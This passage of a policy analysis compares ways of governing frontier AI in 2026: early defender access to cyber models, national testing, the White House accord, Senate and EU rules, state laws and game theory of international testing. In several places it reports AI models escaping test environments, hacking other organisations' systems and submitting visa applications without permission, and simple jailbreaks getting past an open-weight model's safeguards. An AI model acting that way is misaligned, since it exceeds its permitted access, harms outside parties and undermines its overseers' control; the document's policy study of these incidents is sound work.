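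Each new model also finds flaws that the last one missed. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access for approved defenders and reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in the kernel (the core) of one popular operating system, any of which could give an intruder greater control. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, and researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and produce 948 exploits that give an attacker greater control of a Linux system, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). Some of the Firefox flaws may have been in new code, but Mozilla had repaired 271 flaws only months before, so a single period of early access isn't enough to find them all.

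### How much a 30-day lead protects

The value of early access depends on how fast defenders patch. Suppose that defenders find a flaw on the first day of their lead, that a patch exists immediately, and that they fix a constant fraction of the remaining vulnerable systems in each period. The share still exposed when attackers get the model is then

share exposed = (1/2)^(lead ÷ halving time),

where the halving time is how long defenders take to patch half of the systems that are still vulnerable. With a halving time of 10 days, a 30-day lead contains three halvings and leaves an eighth of the systems exposed. With a halving time of 60 days, the same lead contains half a halving, and about 71% stay exposed.

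| Lead over attackers | Exposed if halving takes 10 days | Exposed if halving takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.5% | 71% |
| 90 days | 0.2% | 35% |
| 150 days | less than 0.01% | 18% |

Assuming an immediate patch is optimistic. Anthropic found in May that a serious open-source flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If writing the patch takes the first 14 days of a 30-day lead, 16 days remain to install it, and the exposed share rises to about 33% in the fast case and 83% in the slow one. Two weeks is probably an underestimate, because the average can only count flaws that had been patched, and most of the reported flaws had not been.

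Defenders differ in how quickly they can install fixes. A browser maker can update most of its users within days, but a water company may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can change a control system. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time maintainers get before the company publishes a serious flaw. The period falls from 90 days to 30 in January 2027, which Anthropic says is because other people's models increasingly find the same flaws. The policy makes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, for which Anthropic will agree a schedule with the vendor. Thirty days is least useful for the electricity, water and hospital systems that Order 14409 is most intended to protect.

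The actual lead after Mythos Preview was longer than 30 days. On 29 September, more than five months after Glasswing began, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Under the table's slow assumption, a five-month lead would leave 18% of systems exposed to each flaw defenders found at the start, and a larger share exposed to each flaw they found later.

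Some critics think restricted access makes defenders worse off. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could already run capable open-weight models in secret while most defenders had no access to Mythos. This harm is real, and it grows as open-weight models improve. Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by widening access. Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*, and OpenAI opened Daybreak to approved individuals. But each additional user makes it more likely that the model, or an attack built with it, reaches the wrong person, so no size of programme avoids both problems.

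The companies ran Glasswing and Daybreak and chose most of the partners, but a government can do things that a company can't, such as order its own agencies to patch. Order 14409 gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on the defence of civilian federal systems. The order's clearinghouse could also keep organisations from overloading a volunteer maintainer with reports of the same flaw. Because patching is now the bottleneck, this coordination may be more useful than the 30 days of access.

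### The home state has legal power over the developer

A government can summon a company's executives, inspect its offices and fine it only where it has jurisdiction. The Bletchley statement on testing also divided the work by jurisdiction. Most leading developers are American, so US jurisdiction matters most.

The June intervention showed how strong that power is. It took a product away from users worldwide in an afternoon, which no treaty organisation could have done. Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, 18 days later.

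The government's legal authority to do this is unsettled. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Rasser cited a *Harvard Law Review* analysis pointing out that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner prompts a model on an American server. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that no statute authorised the directive. Rasser proposes a law creating a security review agency with its own emergency powers. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic also wants an agency with explicit power to test frontier models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Both proposals would give the government clear authority, but they are incompatible with a purely voluntary system.

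A new American law would not constrain Z.ai, a Chinese lab. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August the company gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. This was early access on the same principle as Glasswing. By 17 September, when CAISI published its assessment, the model was open-weight. The US government could test the model and warn people about it, but could not require Z.ai to delay the release.

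Supporters can say that China has the same power over Z.ai that the United States has over Anthropic, and that few models would escape review if every state with a frontier developer used this power. That is true, but the premise then depends on the choices of other governments. Even so, someone has to enforce any rule on a developer, including a treaty rule, and the home state is the obvious candidate. National bodies would therefore still enforce the rules under an international agreement.

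### National bodies can act now

National governments can set up oversight faster than they can negotiate a treaty. American agencies took two months to produce their framework, and Britain launched its institute in time to test the next year's models. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, and AI developers would release and replace several generations of models in that time.

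The Trump administration also says it does not want a central authority at all, and has said so more bluntly over time. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States declined to sign the closing statement. Britain declined too, partly because it thought the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. In his speech, Vance also asked for international regimes that would encourage AI development, so he did not reject international rules completely.

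In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, went further and told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although it assesses evidence and can't regulate anyone. Later that month Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still joined dozens of countries, including China, in signing the summit's declaration, which was non-binding and so didn't create the central authority it objects to.

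It is somewhat circular for the American government to refuse to negotiate and then defend national testing on the ground that agreement is out of reach. "Major powers reject central control" is also too broad, given that China hosted the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization. But the circularity is a criticism of the American government, and it is less useful to others, such as a British minister who wants next month's models tested and can't wait for Washington to change its position.

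A harder objection is that the United States acted quickly because it asked for so little. Agencies could finish their framework in 60 days partly because it is voluntary and unpublished and gives nobody the power to stop a release. The usual reply is that staff, secure computers and test methods take time to build, and any later system, national or international, will need them. That is a good reason to start now, but it doesn't justify stopping at the current framework. If a workable treaty existed, speed would not be a reason to reject it.

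### National bodies answer to voters and courts

In his London speech, Sunak also said that only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe. Voters can remove a government that lets a dangerous model through or blocks a useful one for bad reasons. A company's customers have no such vote, and an international inspectorate would be less directly accountable to voters than a national government is.

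American practice gives voters little information to judge it by. The benchmark is classified, the framework is unpublished, and Lutnick never officially released the June letter. Rasser described the government's methods as opaque, unpredictable and vulnerable to personality. The political background made this worse. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and one of its senior officials had called the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a liar with "a god-complex". Rasser said an observer could reasonably suspect that the June order was retaliation, but did not claim that it was.

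Even so, the ordinary checks on a government did start to work. Bloomberg published the contents of the letter within four days. Congressman Sam Liccardo's office posted a letter to the Commerce Department about the controls, dated 18 June, and Legion LegalTech filed its lawsuit on 23 June. Equivalent remedies would be hard to find against an international body, since many such bodies have legal immunity in national courts. Rasser argues that a statutory agency, with safeguards against capture by industry, would make such checks more reliable than when officials improvise. This is an argument for accountable national testing, which the United States does not have.

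A foreign user of Fable 5 had none of these remedies except, perhaps, a lawsuit in an American court. A hospital in Spain lost the model for 18 days, as a bank in Ohio did, but Spanish voters can't punish an American commerce secretary. Accountability to a national electorate works well when the electorate and the people affected are roughly the same, and with frontier models they aren't. The Spanish government can complain on the hospital's behalf, or test models itself if it can get access to them. Supporters of national testing would say that countries deal with most foreign products this way, while opponents would say that a foreign government can't remotely switch off most products.

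### Different regimes can learn from one another

US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could serve as a laboratory for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. The same reasoning supports having several national testing regimes. Nobody yet knows whether 30 days is long enough for a review, or whether an intelligence agency makes a better evaluator than a civilian institute. If Britain and the United States test models differently, each can see which approach finds more problems. OpenAI's Chris Lehane makes a similar argument about US states, which he calls "reverse federalism", in which state laws serve as a bridge to an eventual national standard.

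Some of this learning already happens. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks, and Anthropic then cited the result to American readers. By June, OpenAI had agreed trusted-access arrangements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November, describes similar access for NATO. These governments can compare what the same models find in different networks.

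But learning depends on published results, and the White House has reportedly restricted what CAISI can publish. There has been at least one exception, since CAISI published an assessment in September of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights were already public. Other countries can learn how CAISI judges a foreign competitor's model, but much less about how it judges an unreleased American one. Allies may well get more in private, but other countries get very little.

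Brandeis's condition that the experiment pose no risk to others also fails for the most dangerous models. If one country's light rules let a developer publish a model that can help to make a biological weapon, other countries are exposed to the danger too. Differences between national regimes are most useful on questions of method, such as how to write a test or how long to run it, where one country's mistake does limited damage. A supporter of national regimes still needs all of them to observe some minimum standard for which models should never be published.

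### A first step or a lasting arrangement

The arguments from secret knowledge, legal power and accountability would still apply if countries agreed a treaty, because someone would still have to handle classified threats, enforce the rules on developers and answer to the public. The arguments from early access, speed and learning support national testing only as a first step. The head start from early access lasts until other developers catch up, and speed matters until a slower institution is ready. Learning is supposed to produce common methods, and once countries have them, they have less reason to keep separate regimes.

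Advocates divide along similar lines. Anthropic wants a national agency now, together with a global standards body that could slow or pause releases. It has also suggested a treaty with China on self-improving AI, modelled on the Cold War agreements that limited nuclear missiles. Rasser wants an American agency that leads to mutual recognition among allies. In his UN and New Delhi speeches, Kratsios presented national control as the right permanent arrangement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asks for cooperation between developers and the US government. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, he does not address whether other countries should be involved.

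## Company pledges or binding national law

American testing is voluntary for developers, and in the autumn of 2026 Washington was divided over whether it should stay voluntary. The White House wanted developers to police themselves and persuaded six companies to sign a pledge, while a group of senators was drafting a law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the pledge and then published a plan for much stricter legislation. The European Union and California had already made some duties compulsory, so there is a little experience of what a law can and can't do.

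### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. The text sets out four steps for any company that trains and deploys frontier models.

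First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. This monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the fixes happen.

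The phrase about hacking was a response to recent accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which a model went beyond its test environment.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But the outside auditor checks the accounts against standards that the company didn't write, and a listed company must publish the result. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the companies meet regularly to work out the standards among themselves. None of the four steps requires a company to publish a bad audit or hold back a model that fails one.

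The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and the companies were already doing some of what they promised. The Biden administration had collected similar pledges, which companies intended to keep until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Three years later, Congress was still discussing what such rules should contain.

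A pledge also covers only the companies that sign it. Microsoft had a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with CAISI testing agreements in May, and Amazon was in neither group.

### The task force and its deadlines

Within a week, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee the government's response. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

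The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. If the count began that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the members commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account of the meeting.

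That same week the task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a task force vice chair, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards).

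This demand for incident reports is the closest the White House has come to a compulsory rule since the accord, but the accord sets no penalty for a late report. A company that remembers how the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 in June would probably report promptly anyway. Still, nobody knows what counts as late under an unstated threat, whereas a statute can set a deadline in hours or days.

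On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines for the accord's promises. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord.

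The deadline for hiring auditors does add something, because a company with no auditor on 1 January will plainly have missed it. However, the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because each company has to hire its auditor at least a month before the minimum standards are due. If the auditors help to write the standards, they will later be auditing their own work.

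### The case for self-policing

Speed is the best argument for the accord. The companies went from a one-page statement to dated commitments in just over two months. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Developers released and replaced several generations of models in those five years, and the original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. California is a counterexample, since its frontier law took effect about a year after it was introduced. A short law about disclosure is evidently much quicker to pass than a long one about nearly every use of AI.

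Companies also know more about their models than legislators do. A developer can watch a model throughout training, and its engineers know which tests have stopped being informative. If a legislature writes a particular test into law, the test may be useless two years later but still required. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

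Trump pointed to the companies' incentives, saying, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). House Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord as a statement of principles that sets expectations. Vance also preferred working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

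Developers have a commercial incentive to prevent harm to their own customers. A bank whose AI agent deletes its records will change supplier. The incentive is weaker when the victims are strangers. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the patients are not the developer's customers, and investigators may not find out which model the criminals used. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made this objection when he told the Associated Press that the public suffers the consequences when developers in a race make unsafe decisions. He wanted legal liability and regulation.

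There is also evidence that internal warnings aren't enough. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. People at OpenAI apparently saw a problem coming but couldn't make the executives act. The accord's board committee is meant for this situation and might have helped, because it would hear from the safety staff directly. But directors have a duty to the company, which may gain from a release that exposes everyone else to a risk. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, therefore asks how to make the labs' decisions serve the public interest.

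### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The signatories disagreed about what the accord had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", Basu reported.

In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block a training run that was too risky. After building a much stronger model, a developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one, but Amodei does not want a general pause.

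The last two measures apply before a model is on sale, so the plan does more than regulate releases. Developers use their own models for research, so a dangerous model could do harm inside the company, or help to produce a worse successor, before its release. Several of the accidents that led to the accord happened during testing, and a power to block releases wouldn't have prevented them.

How much the wait would slow a developer depends on how much its new model contributes to its research. Suppose a company builds a much stronger model every six months and can't start on the next until the last one is ready to help. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months. The actual delay would be shorter because its researchers could keep using the older model. The delay would be shortest for companies whose models contribute least to their research, which is sensible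 because they present less of the danger Amodei is worried about.

A power to block training would be hard to use well, because officials would have to judge a model before it exists, using its design and the behaviour of earlier versions. A centre as small as CAISI would struggle to do this for even one company.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of its regulator and uses the rules for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. Licensing is particularly vulnerable to capture. Preparing a safety case and hosting evaluators might cost about the same for a company with 50 employees as for one with 5,000, and the small company couldn't sell its model until it had paid for both. If the large companies also supply the regulator's experts, they can end up setting the requirements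 for their future rivals.

The risk of capture is a serious objection to binding law, but it applies to the accord too. Six large companies meet to write standards for the industry, with the government's approval and without the smaller developers. Several of them also saw the August testing framework, which outsiders still couldn't read in October. A law can at least exempt small companies openly, as California's does by applying its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The risk of capture is a good reason to be careful about who writes the rules and who has to obey them, but a weaker reason to have no rules, especially when the rules would also slow down the company proposing them.

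### The Senate draft and Cantwell's framework

Senators have not gone as far as Amodei. Majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September. No text had appeared by mid-month, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms Reuters had described.

The bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and their developers could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

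Those terms fall short of licensing, because a company could release its model unless an official blocked it. The government would have to act quickly, so it would need to have tested the model already. The right to go to court would help a developer in the position Anthropic was in that June, because a judge would presumably want to see details of the security concern. If the evidence were classified, the court would need a way to examine it in private, and a developer could lose months of sales even if it won.

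The negotiators had not settled who would do the testing. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to test and verify models. Cruz said he would like a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). If those judges come from private firms that the developers pay, the bill would be more like the accord than its power to block releases suggests.

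Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of these negotiations. On 7 October she published a six-point framework that would give the government a larger role, but no legislative text. NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and update the standards as the risks changed. Government and third-party testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Developers would have to disclose risks to the public and report safety incidents, including any in which a model unsafely improves itself or other models without human instruction.

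Continuous testing suits AI better than a single examination because developers keep changing models after release. A committee aide suggested that national-security experts might be needed to test whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon, while an outside firm might be good at testing whether an agent deceives its operators or escapes from a test environment. This division would keep secret knowledge inside government without requiring the government to hire all the testers.

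Roll Call described the framework as an evolution of Cantwell's previous work. Earlier in 2026 she had co-sponsored a bill that would have established NIST's testing centre in law but kept its testing standards voluntary. The new framework does not settle how it would be enforced. The aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation, but it is unclear from the published outline whether anyone could stop a release.

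### An industry-run regulator

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a compromise on 14 July in which a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), would test models. American brokerage firms fund FINRA, a private organisation that writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA.

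The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three former officials and policy experts, describes how companies would submit models to the new body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Bessent had helped to develop.

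A private body funded by industry could hire experts the government can't afford and change its tests without waiting for Congress. But FINRA is effective because federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to it. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked its test results could leave the body. The second stage of Hassabis's plan therefore needs binding legislation as much as the Senate bill does.

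The Council on Foreign Relations analysis supports the general idea but finds five problems with it. The most familiar is a lack of independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. FINRA tries to avoid this problem by having more public than industry governors on its board, but critics worry that the public governors can gradually acquire their own conflicts of interest. The same objection applies to the auditors that the six companies agreed to hire by 31 December.

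A body with early access to every company's models would face a security problem that FINRA never had. It would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be state secrets. Allied governments would also be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that American companies fund. Testers currently see only what each company agrees to show them, and few people outside industry can do the work. The science of testing frontier models is not yet settled, so a certificate may be out of date soon after the body issues it.

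The analysis recommends splitting the body's work into three parts. Only neutral funders should pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Industry could pay for shared testing equipment, and evaluation would be a separate function with its own finances. This would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, but someone outside the industry would have to fund the standards every year.

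### What the EU AI Act can compel

The European Union's AI Act is the main working example of compulsory access. It applies to general-purpose models on the EU market wherever the developer is based, and places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning they will reach it, which may be well before release.

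Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains one way to meet these duties. Unlike a pledge, the Act applies whether or not a company agrees to it, so Meta still has these duties even though it refused to sign the code in 2025.

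Most of the testing is still the developer's job. The Commission's AI Office can step in under four articles:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.
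- Article 93 lets it ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives false information, refuses access or ignores a request under Article 93.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

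The Act therefore gives the Commission a legal right to examine a model against its developer's wishes, which no American testing agency has. It does not require a licence, so a developer can release a new model in Europe before the Commission has tested it. Requesting documents, evaluating the model and ordering its withdrawal is likely to take the Commission months, whereas the American government switched off Fable 5 in an afternoon. The European procedure may be too slow for a model that could cause harm within days, but the developer knows the rules and has a right of appeal.

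The EU's 2026 changes grew out of the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025. Its main purpose was to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The proposal did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, or the Commission's power to enforce them, which began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

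Those enforcement powers were only four months old in early December, so there is little experience to judge them by. The main test will come if a large American company refuses access and the Commission has to decide whether to fine it, knowing that Washington objects to foreign regulation of American technology. If officials are afraid to use these powers, the law may achieve less than a voluntary agreement that companies keep.

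### State laws and the fight over federal override

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) imposes lighter legal requirements. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model they release and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

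SB 53 makes some company promises legally binding, because a company that violates its own published framework breaks the law. But a company can limit these duties by promising little, and the fine is small for a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The law probably works mainly by giving investors, journalists and future legislators something to check.

That is close to its intended purpose, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait too long. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions while giving state bodies ways to verify their claims, and it should produce evidence for better laws later. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information about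 serious incidents. Finding independent people to do this won't be easy. Of those who worked on the report, one has since gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, as Ziosi notes. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois has followed California's general approach, in which developers publish their safety practices and let officials check them. These transparency laws don't require developers to get a state's permission before releasing a model.

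The Senate draft would override state AI laws. Cruz has complained of a "burgeoning patchwork" of them, and developers have some reason to object. A single accident involving the same model could require separate reports to different states on different deadlines, and the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for people in other states, who had no vote on it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

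In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The main objection was that states would lose their rules and get nothing in return. That objection would apply equally to a federal law that only repeated the September accord. It would be weaker against a law with compulsory testing, prompt incident reports and a power to block releases, because California has no compulsory testing and no power to block releases. Even then, Congress could keep the state disclosure rules alongside the federal ones. Whether the override is worthwhile depends on the contents of the federal law, which the senators had not published.

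### The options compared

| Arrangement | Status | Who tests | What is compulsory | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements and Order 14409 | In operation | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies | Nothing | Nobody under these arrangements |
| September accord | Signed; first deadline 31 December 2026 | The company and an auditor it hires | Nothing | The company |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | The developer |
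| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | The developer | Published safety practices, incident reports | The developer |
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement since August 2026 | The developer; the Commission if it chooses | Evaluation, incident reports, information and access on demand | The Commission, within the EU |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026 | In dispute | Designing models to prevent catastrophic risks | The federal government, subject to the courts |
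| Cantwell's framework | Principles only | Government and third parties | NIST standards, testing, audits, incident reports | Undecided |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | Risk assessments, testing, a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | The government could block risky training |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | An industry-funded body | Nothing at first; later, review before US deployment | The body or its government supervisor, once review is compulsory |

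## The case for an international agreement

The European Union can order a developer to withdraw a model from Europe, and California can fine a company that hides a serious incident. Neither can stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model that criminals in a third country then use to attack a hospital in Lyon or Sacramento. Supporters of an international agreement cite this gap first. They add that a country that tests carefully can lose business to one that doesn't, and that most countries have no leading developer whose models they could test.

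### Harm that crosses borders

A government that tests a model pays for the whole test but gets only part of the benefit, because many of the people it protects live elsewhere. Suppose testing a new model costs the developer's home country 10 units, counting staff, computing and delay, and averts harm worth 30 worldwide, for a net gain of 20. If a quarter of that harm would have fallen on the home country, testing would cost the country 10 to prevent 7.5 in harm, so a government that considers only its own citizens wouldn't test. If the share were half, testing would prevent 15 in harm to the country, and the government would test without a treaty.

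More generally, a self-interested country tests when

its share of the harm > cost of testing ÷ worldwide harm averted,

and with these numbers the right-hand side is a third. The United States may well be above that line for cyberattacks, since American banks and companies are such attractive targets. That would help to explain why Washington built a hacking benchmark without waiting for anyone else. France, the home of Mistral, has less than 1% of the world's population. If an epidemic harmed everyone equally, a test would have to avert more than 100 times its cost before it paid for France alone.

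The argument for an international agreement is weaker for the worst dangers. If the harm is 3,000 instead of 30, a country that bears only 1% of it still saves 30 by testing, three times the cost of 10. A government that believed its own evaluators' warnings about an engineered disease wouldn't need a treaty to make it act. The gap between national and global interests matters more when tests are expensive and the danger is moderate, or when a government doubts that the danger is real.

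Now suppose two countries each have a developer, and each country bears a quarter of the harm from either developer's models. If both countries test, each spends 10 and saves 15, with 7.5 coming from its own test and 7.5 from the other country's. The table shows one country's net gain.

| | The other country tests | The other country doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| This country tests | 5 | −2.5 |
| This country doesn't test | 7.5 | 0 |

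Each country gains 2.5 by skipping its own test, whatever the other does. So neither tests and both get 0, though each would get 5 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty that both countries keep would get each of them 5, but either could gain 2.5 by breaking it, so the treaty needs a way to detect cheating.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries in the AI race. Restraint isn't rational in a single round of the game above, but it can become so if the countries expect to deal with each other for years. A country that cheats gains 2.5 once, then loses 5 in every later year because the other side stops testing too. With these numbers, cheating is worthwhile only for a government that values next year's gains at less than a third of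 this year's. This assumes the other side notices within a year, and the agreement is worth much less if a country can cheat undetected for a decade.

### The cost of being careful alone

Competition makes the problem worse, because a test delays a release and a rival that doesn't test can win customers in the meantime. Suppose the country that bears half the harm, and was willing to test by itself, loses another 8 in business if its rival doesn't test. Testing now costs it 18 and saves it 15, so it stops. If both countries test, neither loses the 8. An agreement can therefore preserve testing that a country would have done if it had no competitor. In practice, the loss depends on how close the rival is. A 30-day review loses a company little business if its rivals are six months behind, but a good deal if they are level.

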